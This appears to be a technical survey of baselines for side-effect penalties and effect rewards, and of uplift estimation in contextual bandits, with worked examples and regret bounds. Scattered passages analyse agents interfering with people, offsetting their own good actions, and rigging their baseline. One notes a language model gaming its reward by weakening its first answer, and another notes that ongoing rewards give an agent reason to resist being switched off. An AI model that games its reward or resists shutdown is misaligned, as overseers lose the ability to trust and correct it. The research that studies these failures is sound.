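With the starting-state baseline, the agent loses points once the person has eaten the sushi, because nothing can bring it back. The agent therefore stops the person from eating it, even though the agent would not have caused that change. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. With the inaction baseline, an intact vase counts as a deviation because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The agent collects its 50 points and then undoes its rescue of the vase to stop the penalty. They call this offsetting.

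Both faults also depended on the deviation measure. A version of relative reachability that ignores how long it takes to reach a state did not produce offsetting, because the agent can always put the vase back, so moving it incurs no penalty. A cruder measure, the difficulty of returning to the baseline state, did not produce interference in the Sushi world. The agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum. The agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, which is rarely available outside a simulation.

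Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found interference again with a different method, which rewards an agent for staying able to complete other tasks later. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi in every episode. It never took the sushi when the reward counted only tasks that would still have been possible if the agent had done nothing. When a neural network approximated the reward, as larger problems would require, adding this baseline reduced the rate of taking the sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode.

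### Should an agent undo its own work?

The 2018 stepwise baseline avoids both faults, but it has trouble with delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time the vase hits the ground, skipping the agent's most recent action would no longer save it. The usual fix is to simulate the future twice, once from the current state and once from the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing further in either. The agent then receives the penalty when it lets go of the vase.

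In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues showed that this fix is not enough. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The simulation predicts the broken vase, so the agent loses points when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. An inaction baseline that runs from the start of the episode gives the agent a reason to close the door, because the vase would be intact if the agent had stayed at home.

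Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo something the agent did, but the first is good and the second is bad. Krakovna and colleagues argue that this is because saving the vase on the belt was the task, while exposing the vase in the house to the wind was a by-product of going shopping. They recommend running the baseline from the start and changing the task reward so that the agent earns points for every step that the task remains done. An agent that earns a point for each step with the vase intact will not put it back on the belt.

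Lindner and colleagues make three objections to this proposal. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore harm that the finished task continues to cause. Second, many tasks have no finished state, only rewards that accumulate along the way. Third, an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing a task has a reason to resist being switched off. They prefer a baseline that uses a causal model to separate the consequences of reaching the goal, which the agent should leave in place, from all other effects, which it may undo. They do not have a version for tasks without a definite goal.

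The right baseline may also depend on how much time has passed. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that it is useful to close a door a moment after opening it, but that reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that rely on it. As a compromise, they suggest a baseline that runs from the start of a limited time window. None of these objections is supported by an experiment, and researchers have not agreed on which baseline to use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, because that baseline penalises each action only once and never penalises doing nothing.

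The danger of inaction is also harder to avoid with the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with what would happen if the agent stopped acting at that moment. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that an agent driving on a winding road would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would cause a crash that spilled it too. Their 2020 paper describes the baseline as what happens by default, which need not be safe, while Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy. This choice affects the penalty because, if the default includes a disaster, the agent isn't penalized for any harm that the disaster would have caused.

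### Which findings apply to rewards

A side-effect penalty measures distance from the baseline or counts only losses, so the agent can never gain by departing from the baseline. An effect reward can also be positive. At step t it equals v(sₜ) − v(s′ₜ), where v(s) is the value of state s, sₜ is the actual state and s′ₜ is the baseline state. This reward avoids several of the faults above.

If s′ₜ is the starting state, the policy has no new reason to interfere by taking someone's sushi, because the designer subtracts the same v(s₀) whatever the policy does. But the policy also gets credit for improvements that would have happened without it. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) define the baseline as the expected total value if nobody deploys the agent, and treat anything below that as detrimental. In their example, people are already moving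 the world towards a state they like. The total value would be about 4.1 if the world stayed as it was at the start, and about 7.8 if people carried on without the agent. An agent that achieves 6 looks beneficial compared with the starting state, even though people would have done better without it.

Offsetting also disappears. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so saving it counts as a gain of one vase. The agent would lose that gain by putting the vase back.

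Penalties can also discourage the agent from acting at all. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can happen in chaotic environments, where even an ordinary movement eventually changes the weather, so every action seems to have a large impact. *RLVP* (2026) reports an extreme case in which agents trained on a penalty alone ended every run with zero task success. Under an effect reward, doing nothing earns zero and a helpful action earns more, so the policy has a reason to act. Chaotic changes that are as likely to help as to hurt only add noise to the reward.

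Some of that noise comes from comparing the actual outcome with an average. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time, so the average baseline is 0.9 intact vases. An agent that doesn't interfere scores +0.1 when the vase stays intact and −0.9 when it breaks, so its score averages zero but varies a lot. If the baseline includes what the person did in that run, the agent scores exactly zero every time. *Look Back* (2026) applies this idea by training a model to predict what would have happened under other actions and using the predicted returns as baselines. If the predictions are exact, the baselines add no bias. Otherwise, the bias is bounded by the model's error.

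The stepwise baseline's problem with delayed effects also applies to rewards. Just as a penalised agent avoids blame for leaving open a door it opened earlier, a rewarded agent loses credit for good it did earlier.

### When a patch beats a repair

Suppose a machine is broken and produces nothing. A policy can repair it permanently, after which it produces 10 items per step, or patch it, after which it produces 9 items for one step and then breaks again. Over five steps, repairing the machine at the start produces 50 items and patching it at every step produces 45.

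Now give the policy an immediate stepwise-inaction reward, which compares each step's output with what the machine would have produced if the policy had done nothing at that step:

reward at step t = Y(sₜ, aₜ) − Y(sₜ, ∅).

| Step | Repair: output | Repair: output if the policy skips this step | Repair: reward | Patch: output | Patch: output if the policy skips this step | Patch: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
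| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 50 | 40 | 10 | 45 | 0 | 45 |

Patching the machine scores 45, and repairing it scores 10. The policy earns credit for the repair only once, because a working machine is the default from the second step onwards. The patch leaves the machine broken by default, so the policy can earn credit for patching it again at every step. The highest-scoring plan is to patch the machine four times and repair it at the last step, which earns 46.

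If the policy had never acted, the machine would have stayed broken and produced nothing in any of the five steps. Relative to that baseline, the repair earns a reward of 50 and the patch earns 45. The difference of 5 matches the difference in output because both plans now have the same baseline.

Simulating the future corrects the stepwise reward as well, if the simulation runs to the end. Let W(s) be the total output from state s onwards if the policy does nothing more. The reward for a step is then

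[Y(sₜ, aₜ) + W(sₜ₊₁)] − W(sₜ).

In the sum of the rewards, each W(sₜ₊₁) cancels against the same term in the next step, leaving the total output minus W(s₁), the output if the policy had never acted. The repair earns all 50 at the first step and nothing later, while the patch earns 9 at each step. But the simulation has to be long enough. If it covers only four steps, including the current one, the repair earns 40 and the patch again earns more in total.

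The same sum resolves the door example for effect rewards. Opening the door earns −1 because the vase will then break, and closing it earns +1 because that prevents the break. An agent that does both gets 0 in total, while one that leaves the door open gets −1. A penalty that counts only losses omits the +1, which is why the penalised agent had no reason to close the door. So for effect rewards, the stepwise and never-acted baselines agree if the designer counts all later consequences, which mostly removes the dispute over undoing.

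### When the policy can worsen its baseline

The patching policy leaves a bad default in place, but other policies can earn reward by creating one. Suppose a machine produces 10 items per step on its own. The policy can modify it so that it produces 8 items at each step if someone presses a button, and nothing otherwise. Under the immediate stepwise reward, leaving the machine alone earns nothing. Modifying it earns −2 at the first step, when output falls from 10 to 8. Pressing the button then earns 8 at each of the next four steps, because the machine would otherwise produce nothing. Over the five steps, the policy earns 30 for reducing total output from 50 to 40. If the baseline were a world in which the policy never acted, it would earn −10.

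*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes a similar problem with an envelope that contains a reward function. An agent told to maximise the function someone wrote there an hour ago cannot influence its target, which the paper calls uninfluenceable. If the target is instead whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write that function itself, and the paper calls this kind of target riggable. The stepwise baseline is riggable because the policy's earlier actions help determine it.

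A policy can rig even the never-acted baseline when the designer has to estimate it. Suppose every customer of a shop buys 10 items a month. The policy gives half of them priority delivery, which makes everyone else's parcels late. Those with priority now buy 10.5 items and the others buy 9. If the shop uses the others' purchases to estimate what the priority customers would have bought without priority delivery, it measures an uplift of 1.5 items per priority customer, although average purchases have fallen to 9.75. Similarly, a language model rewarded for improving on its own first answer can raise its reward by making that answer weak.

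The designer can prevent this by taking the baseline from something the policy cannot affect, such as records from before it started, a simulation in which it never acts, or a separate group of customers that its actions do not reach. Old records go out of date as conditions change, but any update should also come from a source the policy cannot affect, or the policy could gain reward by making the baseline worse.

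## Estimating the effect from randomised actions

Even after choosing a baseline, a designer can observe each customer's outcome under either the action or the baseline, but not both. If the policy picks its actions partly at random and the designer knows the probabilities, the designer can estimate the effect without modelling the baseline.

### Two models and a subtraction

The most direct method is to fit one model to the customers who got the email and another to those who didn't, then subtract the second model's prediction from the first's. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, call this the T-learner, where T stands for "two". Pillai's advertising bandit estimated its effects this way.

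Subtracting one model's prediction from the other's combines their errors. If each model predicts a customer's average purchases with a typical error of 1 item, and the errors are independent, the difference has a typical error of √2, or about 1.4 items. That error is small relative to purchases of 10 items, but nearly three times as large as an effect of half an item.

More data shrink both errors, but each model is still trained to predict its own group's outcomes rather than the difference between the groups, as *Cross-Fitting and Averaging for Machine Learning Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2020) points out. Künzel and colleagues give an example with many untreated people, ten treated people and a treatment that adds exactly 1 to everyone's outcome. The untreated outcomes jump at two points, and there are enough data for a model to fit both jumps. With only ten treated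 people, a straight line is the sensible model. Each model is reasonable for its own data, but their difference jumps at both points even though the true effect is constant. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) warns that this kind of bias, which comes from simplifying models to prevent overfitting, is a particular risk when the true effect is close to zero.

A single model that takes the treatment as one more input avoids the mismatch, but its predictions may not depend on the treatment at all. Künzel and colleagues propose the X-learner, which subtracts the untreated model's prediction from each treated person's actual outcome and then fits a simple model to those differences. In the example, the jumps cancel, and a flat line at 1 fits the differences well. The X-learner did well in their simulations, though no method was best in all of them.

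### Centring the action

Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues (2017), in *Action Centered Contextual Bandits*, use the policy's own coin flips instead of a model of the baseline. Let A be 1 if the policy treats and 0 if it does nothing. Let p be the propensity, here the probability that the policy treats, and let R be the observed reward. Action centring multiplies R by A − p. With probability p the policy treats, and the product is (1 − p)Y(1). Otherwise the product is −pY(0). The expected product is therefore

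E[(A − p)R] = p(1 − p)Y(1) − (1 − p)pY(0) = p(1 − p)[Y(1) − Y(0)],

and dividing by p(1 − p) gives the effect. Here is the calculation for a propensity of 0.4, a reward of 12 with treatment and a reward of 10 without.

| Choice | Probability | Reward | A − p | Product | Product ÷ 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.4 | 12 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 30 |
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 10 | −0.4 | −4 | −16.7 |
| Expected value | | | | 0.48 | 2 |

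The true effect is 2, but any single round gives an estimate of either 30 or −16.7. Only the average over many rounds is close to 2. So it is usually better to fit a model of the effect to many of these estimates, as Greenewald and colleagues do, than to use each one as a reward by itself.

Now suppose it is a holiday and both rewards are 100 higher. The expected product is 0.4 × 0.6 × 112 − 0.6 × 0.4 × 110, which is again 0.48. The baseline's contribution to the reward is multiplied by A − p, which averages zero. The baseline can therefore depend on the context in any way and change between rounds without biasing the estimate, as long as it does not depend on the coin flip and one person's treatment does not affect another's reward. But a large baseline does add noise. On the holiday, the two possible estimates are 280 and −183.

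Greenewald and colleagues assume that the effect is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the person's location, and put almost no restrictions on the baseline. Their algorithm is a version of Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. It first picks the most promising treatment, then chooses at random between that treatment and doing nothing, keeping the probability of treating between two limits. With high probability, its regret after T rounds is at most of order d²√T, ignoring logarithms, however complex the baseline is. If ordinary Thompson sampling models the baseline with d′ additional features, its bound is of order (d + d′)²√T. With 4 features for the effect and 7 for the baseline, the factor in front of √T is 16 for their algorithm and 121 for ordinary Thompson sampling. If the baseline changes over time,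 the worst-case regret of ordinary Thompson sampling grows in proportion to T.

Greenewald and colleagues tested their action-centred algorithm on data from HeartSteps, an Android app that, up to five times a day, suggests a walk or a break from sitting. How far someone walks without a suggestion depends on the weather, their plans for the day and much that the app cannot observe, so the baseline is hard to model. In the pilot study, the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6 whenever a participant was available. Greenewald and colleagues replayed 33,797 time points, learning separately for each participant and keeping the probability of sending a suggestion between 0.2 and 0.8. The reward was log(0.5 + x), where x is the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. Ordinary Thompson sampling raised the estimated step count by 1.6% compared with the study's fixed probability, and the action-centred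 version raised it by 3.9%. These are averages over 100 runs on the same records, so they do not show how new participants would respond.

### Why the policy has to keep randomising

A policy that always treats has a propensity of 1, so A − p is zero in every round and the data contain no information about the effect. For example, a shop that emails its customers every Friday cannot separate the effect of the email from the effect of the day.

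Krishnamurthy, Wu and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Semiparametric Contextual Bandits*, prove that any deterministic policy can do very badly if the baseline may change arbitrarily. In their proof, one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other. An adversary who knows the policy's rule can predict its choice, and lowers the baseline by 1 whenever the policy is about to pick the better action. The reward is then zero in every round, so the policy makes the same choices whichever action is better. In one of these two cases it picks the worse action at least half the time, so its regret over T rounds is at least T/2. This also applies to UCB algorithms, because they choose deterministically. If the policy flips a coin after the baseline is fixed, the adversary can't match the baseline to the choice.

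Krishnamurthy and colleagues' algorithm rules out actions that the data show to be worse and randomises among the rest. Its regret is of order d√T. In simulations with two actions and ten features, it performed worst of five algorithms without a shifting baseline. With a shifting baseline, it performed about as well as before, while the other four did much worse.

*Experimental Design for Semiparametric Bandits* (Kim, Kim and Oh, 2025) reduces the bound to order √(dT log K) for K actions, the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of features multiplies the 2017 bound by 4, the 2018 bound by 2 and the 2025 bound by about 1.4. The paper also gives the first bound for this problem that grows only with the logarithm of T when there is a gap between the best action and the next. All these bounds assume that the effect follows a simple formula, and none requires each action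 to affect only a few of the many observed variables.

The 2018 algorithm stops randomising in a given context once only one action is left. That is safe if the model of the effect is right and the effect stays the same. But if people gradually stop responding to a message, a policy that always sends it cannot detect the change, because it has no rounds without the message for comparison.

### What randomising costs

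If treating a customer adds 2 items and the policy must leave 20% of customers alone, it loses 0.4 items per customer on average. Leaving only 1% alone cuts the loss to 0.02 items but makes the estimates much noisier. If rewards have variance σ² around their expected value, the variance of a single-round estimate is σ²/[p(1 − p)], even when the designer subtracts the best possible guess of the baseline.

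| Propensity | 1/[p(1 − p)] | Rounds needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 6.25 | 156 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 11.1 | 278 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 101 | 2,525 |

The d²√T bound excludes the reward lost by randomising, because Greenewald and colleagues measure regret against the best policy under the same probability limits. Measured against a policy free to treat everyone who would benefit, regret grows in proportion to T. Widening the limits reduces that loss, but the constant in the bound grows as the limits approach 0 and 1.

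Yao, Brunskill and colleagues (2020), in *Power Constrained Bandits*, calculate how much a trial has to randomise if it is to detect an effect. The propensity must satisfy p(1 − p) ≥ Δ, where Δ here is a threshold, not a gap. It rises with the noise and falls with the number of participants, the number of decisions and the size of the effect. The lowest propensity allowed is

p_min = [1 − √(1 − 4Δ)] / 2,

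and the highest is 1 − p_min. Take a trial with 20 participants, 90 decisions for each and noise with a standard deviation of 1. For an 80% chance of detecting a constant effect of 0.2 at the usual 5% significance level, the propensity has to stay between about 0.12 and 0.88. For an effect of 0.15, the range shrinks to between 0.26 and 0.74. For an effect of 0.13 no propensity is enough, and the trial needs more participants or more decisions.

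In simulations based on HeartSteps, again with 20 people and 90 days, bandit algorithms had less than an 80% chance of detecting the effect without such limits, and about 80% or more with them. For one algorithm, the limits reduced each person's activity by around 100 steps a day. The chance of detection stayed reasonably high when the model of the average reward was wrong. When the model of the effect left out an important feature, the chance fell to around 40% for one of the algorithms.

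### Fitting a model of the effect

Action centring is noisy when the baseline is large, as the holiday estimates of 280 and −183 show. The R-loss reduces this noise by first subtracting a guess of the expected reward. Write τ(x) for the effect in context x and m(x) for the expected reward under the policy's own mix of actions. The reward is the expected untreated outcome plus Aτ(x) plus noise, while m(x) is the expected untreated outcome plus p(x)τ(x). Subtracting one from the other, as *Debiased Front-Door Learners for Heterogeneous Effects* (2025) sets out, removes the untreated outcome:

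R − m(x) = [A − p(x)]τ(x) + noise.

The R-loss is the average squared error in this equation, and training looks for the function τ that minimises it:

R-loss = E[(R − m(x) − [A − p(x)]τ(x))²].

In the example with rewards of 12 and 10, m is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 10 = 10.8. A treated customer's reward is 1.2 above m, and an untreated customer's is 0.8 below it. An effect of 2 fits both differences exactly, since 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and −0.4 × 2 = −0.8.

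*Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2017) introduced this method for data in which the analyst has to estimate both p and m. For one family of models, it proves that the method has the same error bounds as it would if the analyst knew both, even if the estimates of p and m improve much more slowly as the data grows.

A bandit's designer is in an easier position, because the algorithm sets p itself. Carranza, Krishnamurthy and Athey (2023), in *Flexible and Efficient Contextual Bandits with Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Oracles*, prove that when p is known, any fixed guess of m leads to the same best-fitting effect. Even a guess of zero works, though a better guess reduces noise. For K actions, they write the loss as

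E[(R − m̂(x) − [g(x, a) − Σ_b p(b | x)g(x, b)])²],

where a is the action taken, m̂ is the guess, p(b | x) is the probability of action b, and g is a function whose differences between actions are the estimated effects. The term in square brackets compares the chosen action with the policy's average action.

With two actions, an error in the estimated effect adds p(1 − p) times the squared error to the expected loss, so contexts where the policy hardly randomises get little weight. In methods that divide by the propensity, a few rounds from such contexts can instead dominate the estimate.

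Carranza and colleagues turn any method that minimises the R-loss into a bandit algorithm. After each batch of rounds, the algorithm refits g. It then finds the action â that looks best in the current context and gives each other action the probability

p(a | x) = 1 / (K + γ[g(x, â) − g(x, a)]),

leaving the rest for â. The number γ rises as the estimates improve. With two actions and γ = 80, an action that looks worse by 0.1 gets a probability of 1/10, and one that looks worse by 0.5 gets 1/42. Most of the randomising therefore happens where the estimated effects are close.

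### When the model of the effect is wrong

Suppose a model predicts that a customer will buy 15 items with an email and 12 without, when the true averages are 12 and 10. Its errors are 3 and 2, so with a propensity of 0.4, the mean squared error of its reward predictions is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6. But an error that is the same for every action cancels in the R-loss. The model predicts an effect of 3 when the true effect is 2, so it adds only 0.24 × 1² = 0.24 to the R-loss.

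In general, let e(a) be the model's error for action a and ē its average error over the policy's mix of actions. The model adds

E[(e(a) − ē)²] = E[e(a)²] − E[ē²]

to the R-loss, and this can never exceed the mean squared error of its reward predictions, E[e(a)²]. For any class of models, such as linear ones, the best available model is therefore at least as close to the true effects as to the true rewards. Carranza and colleagues give the intuition that many functions have the right differences between actions, and the true reward function is only one of them. The nearest of many targets can't be further away than any particular one.

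A wrong model of the effect still does harm. For linear models, the regret is at most of order

√(KT(d + log T)) + √(KB) · T,

where B measures how far the best model in the class remains from the true effects. The second term grows in proportion to T, so the policy may keep losing reward however long it learns. The proof only shows that this term is no larger than the corresponding term for a model of rewards.

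Carranza and colleagues compared their algorithm, which models effects, with a similar one that models rewards, in simulations with two actions, 100 context features and 10,000 rounds. Both used linear models. When the true rewards were linear, the algorithms did equally well. When the effect was the same in every context, modelling effects helped only if the algorithms could drop irrelevant features and adjust how much they explored. The effect-modelling algorithm then dropped every feature and soon found the better action, while the reward-modelling one kept the features, because they predicted the reward, and kept exploring.

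The difference was clearest when the baseline had a sudden step that a linear model could not fit. The reward version did little better than choosing at random, while the effect version did noticeably better. When the effects were not linear either, both versions did worse, but the effect version recovered once it could drop features. In all but the first of these simulations, the baseline was harder to model than the effect. That is plausible for walking or shopping, but it is not guaranteed.

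### Adaptive trials that do not settle

Even very large trials can give conflicting results if a bandit assigns the treatments. Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024), in *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, give an example with two decisions per person. At the first decision, a coin flip determines who gets the treatment, which has no effect. The bandit then compares the average rewards of the two actions. One is always slightly ahead by chance, and a common rule called ε-greedy gives that action to almost everyone at the second decision. By then the treatment lowers the reward by 0.25, perhaps because people have tired of it.

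If "almost everyone" means 95%, half of all such trials treat 95% of people at the second decision and average a reward of −0.119. The other half treat 5% and average −0.006. Adding participants shrinks the lead that one action gains by chance, but it doesn't narrow the gap between these averages, because the rule depends only on which action is ahead. Zhang and colleagues found that results still varied between simulated trials with 100,000 people each.

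Estimates of the effect can also differ between the two kinds of trial. Comparing all treated decisions with all untreated ones, regardless of when they happened, suggests that the treatment lowers the reward by 0.16 in the first kind and by 0.02 in the second. Centring each decision with its own propensity and then averaging gives a reduction of 0.125 in both, which is the correct average of 0 and 0.25. Knowing the propensities is not always enough. In a second example, the analyst and the bandit both used a linear model although the true effect was curved. One of the estimated coefficients was positive in some trials and negative in others, and increasing the number of people to a million hardly helped.

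Zhang and colleagues recommend policies whose probabilities change smoothly with the estimated effect, so an estimate near zero gives a propensity near one half. They prove that many standard analyses then converge to a single answer as trials grow. Oralytics, a series of trials of an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, uses a modified version of Thompson sampling with this property. The formula of Carranza and colleagues is smooth for any fixed γ, but γ rises with the amount of data, so when two actions are equally good, tiny chance differences may still change the probabilities substantially.

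### Text that reveals the treatment

Designers can use a language model to turn text, such as a product's title, into features for estimating effects. Feng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation*, did this at the Chinese retailer JD.com to predict which products would respond most to a discount. They warn of treatment leakage, in which the text reveals the treatment, for example because someone added "clearance" to a product's title after deciding to discount it. Randomising the discounts does not prevent this, because randomisation guarantees independence only from what was recorded before the decision, and the title was edited afterwards.

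Leakage can erase the estimated effect. In the example with rewards of 12 and 10, the guess m should be 10.8 for everyone. If the model can infer the treatment from the title, it predicts 12 for treated products and 10 for untreated ones. Subtracting these predictions from the rewards leaves 0 for every product, so the best-fitting effect is 0 instead of 2. If treated and untreated products have separate models, the treated model is trained only on titles containing "clearance", but it has to make predictions from unedited titles when the policy chooses an action.

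Feng and colleagues add a training penalty that increases with how accurately a second model can predict which products were discounted from the network's internal features. They tested it by adding a variable to public marketing data that revealed the treatment and predicted the outcome well in training but barely at all later. The penalty added 0.165 to a score for ranking customers by uplift, but made no detectable difference without the added variable. The score is not a reliable measure of uplift here, because the variable still revealed the treatment during evaluation.

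Using data from a randomised pricing trial at JD.com, Feng and colleagues compared a discount's average effect with its effect on the 30% of products that each model ranked highest. The effect on the top-ranked products was larger than average by 0.258 with the penalty and by 0.106 without it. However, this difference was not significant, and it was reversed in one of five runs. In a one-week live test, the complete pricing policy raised the number of items sold by 5.45% and their total value by 1.91%, but the test could not show how much the penalty contributed. A simpler protection is to save the text as it stood before the policy chose an action and use only that version.

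Leakage is harder to avoid when the text itself is the treatment. Suppose a designer wants to know whether adding "please" to a message brings more replies, and has only old messages to learn from. The designer must compare messages that are alike in every other way. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) warns that the features used to match messages can encode the treatment as well. If they record whether a message contains "please", no message with the word can be matched to one without it. The propensity p given those features is then always 0 or 1, so p(1 − p) is zero. The designer can avoid this by having the policy add "please" at random to finished drafts and computing the features from the drafts before the word is added.

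## The regret guarantee when each action affects few variables

The regret bounds for action-centred algorithms depend on how complicated the effect is, and hold even if an action affects every variable the learner observes. Hsieh and colleagues assume instead that each action affects only a few of these variables. If the learner knows which ones and their baseline values, it can run an ordinary UCB algorithm on a redefined reward and incur far less regret.

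### The model

In each of T rounds of an uplifting bandit, the learner takes one of K actions, sees all m variables and receives their sum as its reward. Action a affects L(a) variables, where L(a) is at most L. L can equal m, but the model offers an advantage only if L is much smaller than m.

Each value is an expected value plus noise ξ. Hsieh and colleagues assume that the noise is 1-sub-Gaussian, which means that

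E[exp(γξ)] ≤ exp(γ²/2) for every number γ.

Roughly, large deviations are no more likely than under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A click recorded as 0 or 1 meets this condition. The noise in different variables may be correlated within a round.

### The algorithm

Hsieh and colleagues call their algorithm for this case UpUCB (bl), where "bl" indicates that it knows the baseline. It works as follows.

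1. The designer supplies the baseline values μ₀(i), a list of the variables that each action affects, and an error probability δ′.
2. The algorithm takes each action once.
3. In every later round, it computes the average μ̂ₐ(i) of each variable i that action a affects, over the n(a) rounds in which it took that action. It also computes the margin c(a) = √(2 ln(1/δ′) / n(a)).
4. It gives each action an index, τ(a) = Σᵢ [μ̂ₐ(i) + c(a) − μ₀(i)], where the sum covers only the variables that a affects.
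5. It takes the action with the highest index.

The index is the estimated uplift plus L(a) margins. Suppose the shop chooses each week, for 500 weeks, between its promotional email and free delivery, and accepts a 5% risk that the guarantee fails. Weekly purchases have a standard deviation of 3, so the margins are three times as wide as in the formula.

| | Email | Free delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks tried so far | 40 | 10 |
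| Customers affected | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Their purchases at baseline | 18 | 10 |
| Their average purchases so far | 18.9 | 12.7 |
| Estimated uplift | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Margin per customer | 2.18 | 4.37 |
| Index | 5.3 | 11.4 |

The shop offers free delivery next because it has done better and the shop has tried it less. An ordinary UCB algorithm that used total sales would need a margin for all five customers, which is 10.9 for the email and 21.8 for free delivery. UpUCB (bl) can compute the index from the combined purchases of the affected customers, without separate data for each one.

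### Deriving the bound

The redefined reward is the sum, over the affected variables, of each value minus its baseline. Its expected value is the uplift u(a), and its noise is the sum of L(a) separate noises. Because the exponential function is convex, any L noises satisfy

exp(γ(ξ₁ + … + ξ_L)) ≤ (1/L) Σᵢ exp(γLξᵢ).

The expected value of each term on the right is at most exp(γ²L²/2), so the sum behaves at worst like noise with standard deviation L, no matter how the variables are correlated. The total reward includes all m variables, so its noise can have standard deviation m.

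After n trials of action a, the average redefined reward differs from u(a) by L(a)√(2 ln(1/δ′)/n) or more with probability at most 2δ′. Because there are K actions and at most T values of n, setting δ′ = δ/(2KT) keeps the probability of any such error at or below δ.

The total margin in action a's index is L(a)c(a). If no such error occurs, the gap of any action that the algorithm takes is at most twice this margin, as with UCB1:

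Δ(a) ≤ 2L(a)c(a), or equivalently n(a) ≤ 8L(a)² ln(2KT/δ) / Δ(a)².

Here n(a) counts the trials before the current one, so the algorithm can take the action one more time. Multiplying by the gap and adding up the worse actions gives Proposition 1 of Hsieh and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ Σₐ [8L(a)² ln(2KT/δ) / Δ(a) + Δ(a)].

If all gaps equal Δ, this bound is of order KL² ln T / Δ. The same proof applied to an ordinary UCB algorithm on the total reward gives a bound of order Km² ln T / Δ.

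An action that affects 30 variables adds about nine times as much to the bound as an action with the same gap that affects ten. The bound does not include the number of variables that the best action affects, because the proof only requires that the best action's index is not too low.

The bound divides by the gaps, so it is useless when they are very small, but actions with very small gaps add little regret each time they are chosen. For any threshold ε, actions with gaps below ε add at most εT to the total regret, and the others add at most about 8KL² ln(2KT/δ)/ε. Choosing ε to balance the two gives a bound of order L√(KT ln T) that holds for any gaps. This bound improves on the one for ordinary UCB by a factor of m/L, instead of the (m/L)² improvement in the gap-dependent bound.

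*Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Vikram Krishnamurthy, 2025) shows that the same argument works for many UCB algorithms. For noise of size σ, its general proof limits the number of trials to about 128σ² ln(1/δ)/Δ², while the proof above has 8σ² in place of 128σ². The constant therefore depends on both how careful the proof is and how hard the problem is.

### How many rounds before the bound is useful?

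Take ten actions and 100 variables, with each action affecting ten variables. Let the nine worse actions all have a gap of 0.2, and let δ be 0.05. The bound is

9 × [8 × 10² × ln(400T) / 0.2 + 0.2] ≈ 36,000 ln(400T).

With L = m = 100, the same formula gives about 3,600,000 ln(400T), which is 100 times larger. But an algorithm that took a worse action in every round would lose only 0.2 per round, so regret cannot exceed 0.2T.

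| Rounds | Largest possible regret | Bound with L = 10 | Bound with L = m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 630,000 | 63 million |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 713,000 | 71 million |
| 10 million | 2 million | 796,000 | 80 million |
| 1 billion | 200 million | 962,000 | 96 million |

The bound falls below the largest possible regret after about 3.8 million rounds for L = 10 and about 467 million for L = m. When T is 3.8 million, the proof limits each worse action to about 423,000 trials, so the nine worse actions together could fill the whole run. In any shorter run, an algorithm could stay within the limit without ever taking the best action.

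A website that makes one decision per second would reach 3.8 million rounds in 44 days and 467 million in almost 15 years. A shop that chooses one promotion a week would need 73,000 years to reach 3.8 million. If every gap were 2 instead of 0.2, the bound for L = 10 would become useful much sooner, after about 29,000 rounds.

A bound above the largest possible regret gives no information about how well the algorithm does, and the actual regret may be much lower. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) describes typical long runs of UCB and Thompson sampling with normal noise. If the standard deviation is 1, regret divided by ln T approaches the sum of 2/Δ over the worse actions. With a standard deviation of 10 and the gaps above, regret grows as about 9,000 ln T, a quarter of the main term in the bound. The bound is higher because it also covers runs in which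 the averages are wrong by almost a full margin.

A designer might therefore want narrower margins, but these raise the risk of large regret. Fan and Glynn prove that algorithms tuned to minimize expected regret in long runs have regret above x with a probability of roughly 1/x, even when x is a sizeable fraction of T. The most likely cause is that the best action gives poor results in its first few trials and the algorithm then rarely takes it. Multiplying exploration by 1 + b cuts the probability to roughly 1/x^(1+b) or less.

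Regret also takes time to start growing logarithmically. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, divide a run into three phases. At first, the algorithm takes all actions about equally often, so regret grows almost in proportion to T. It then begins to detect differences between them, and regret grows like ln T only in the last phase. They warn that many applications may never reach this phase, especially if there are many actions.

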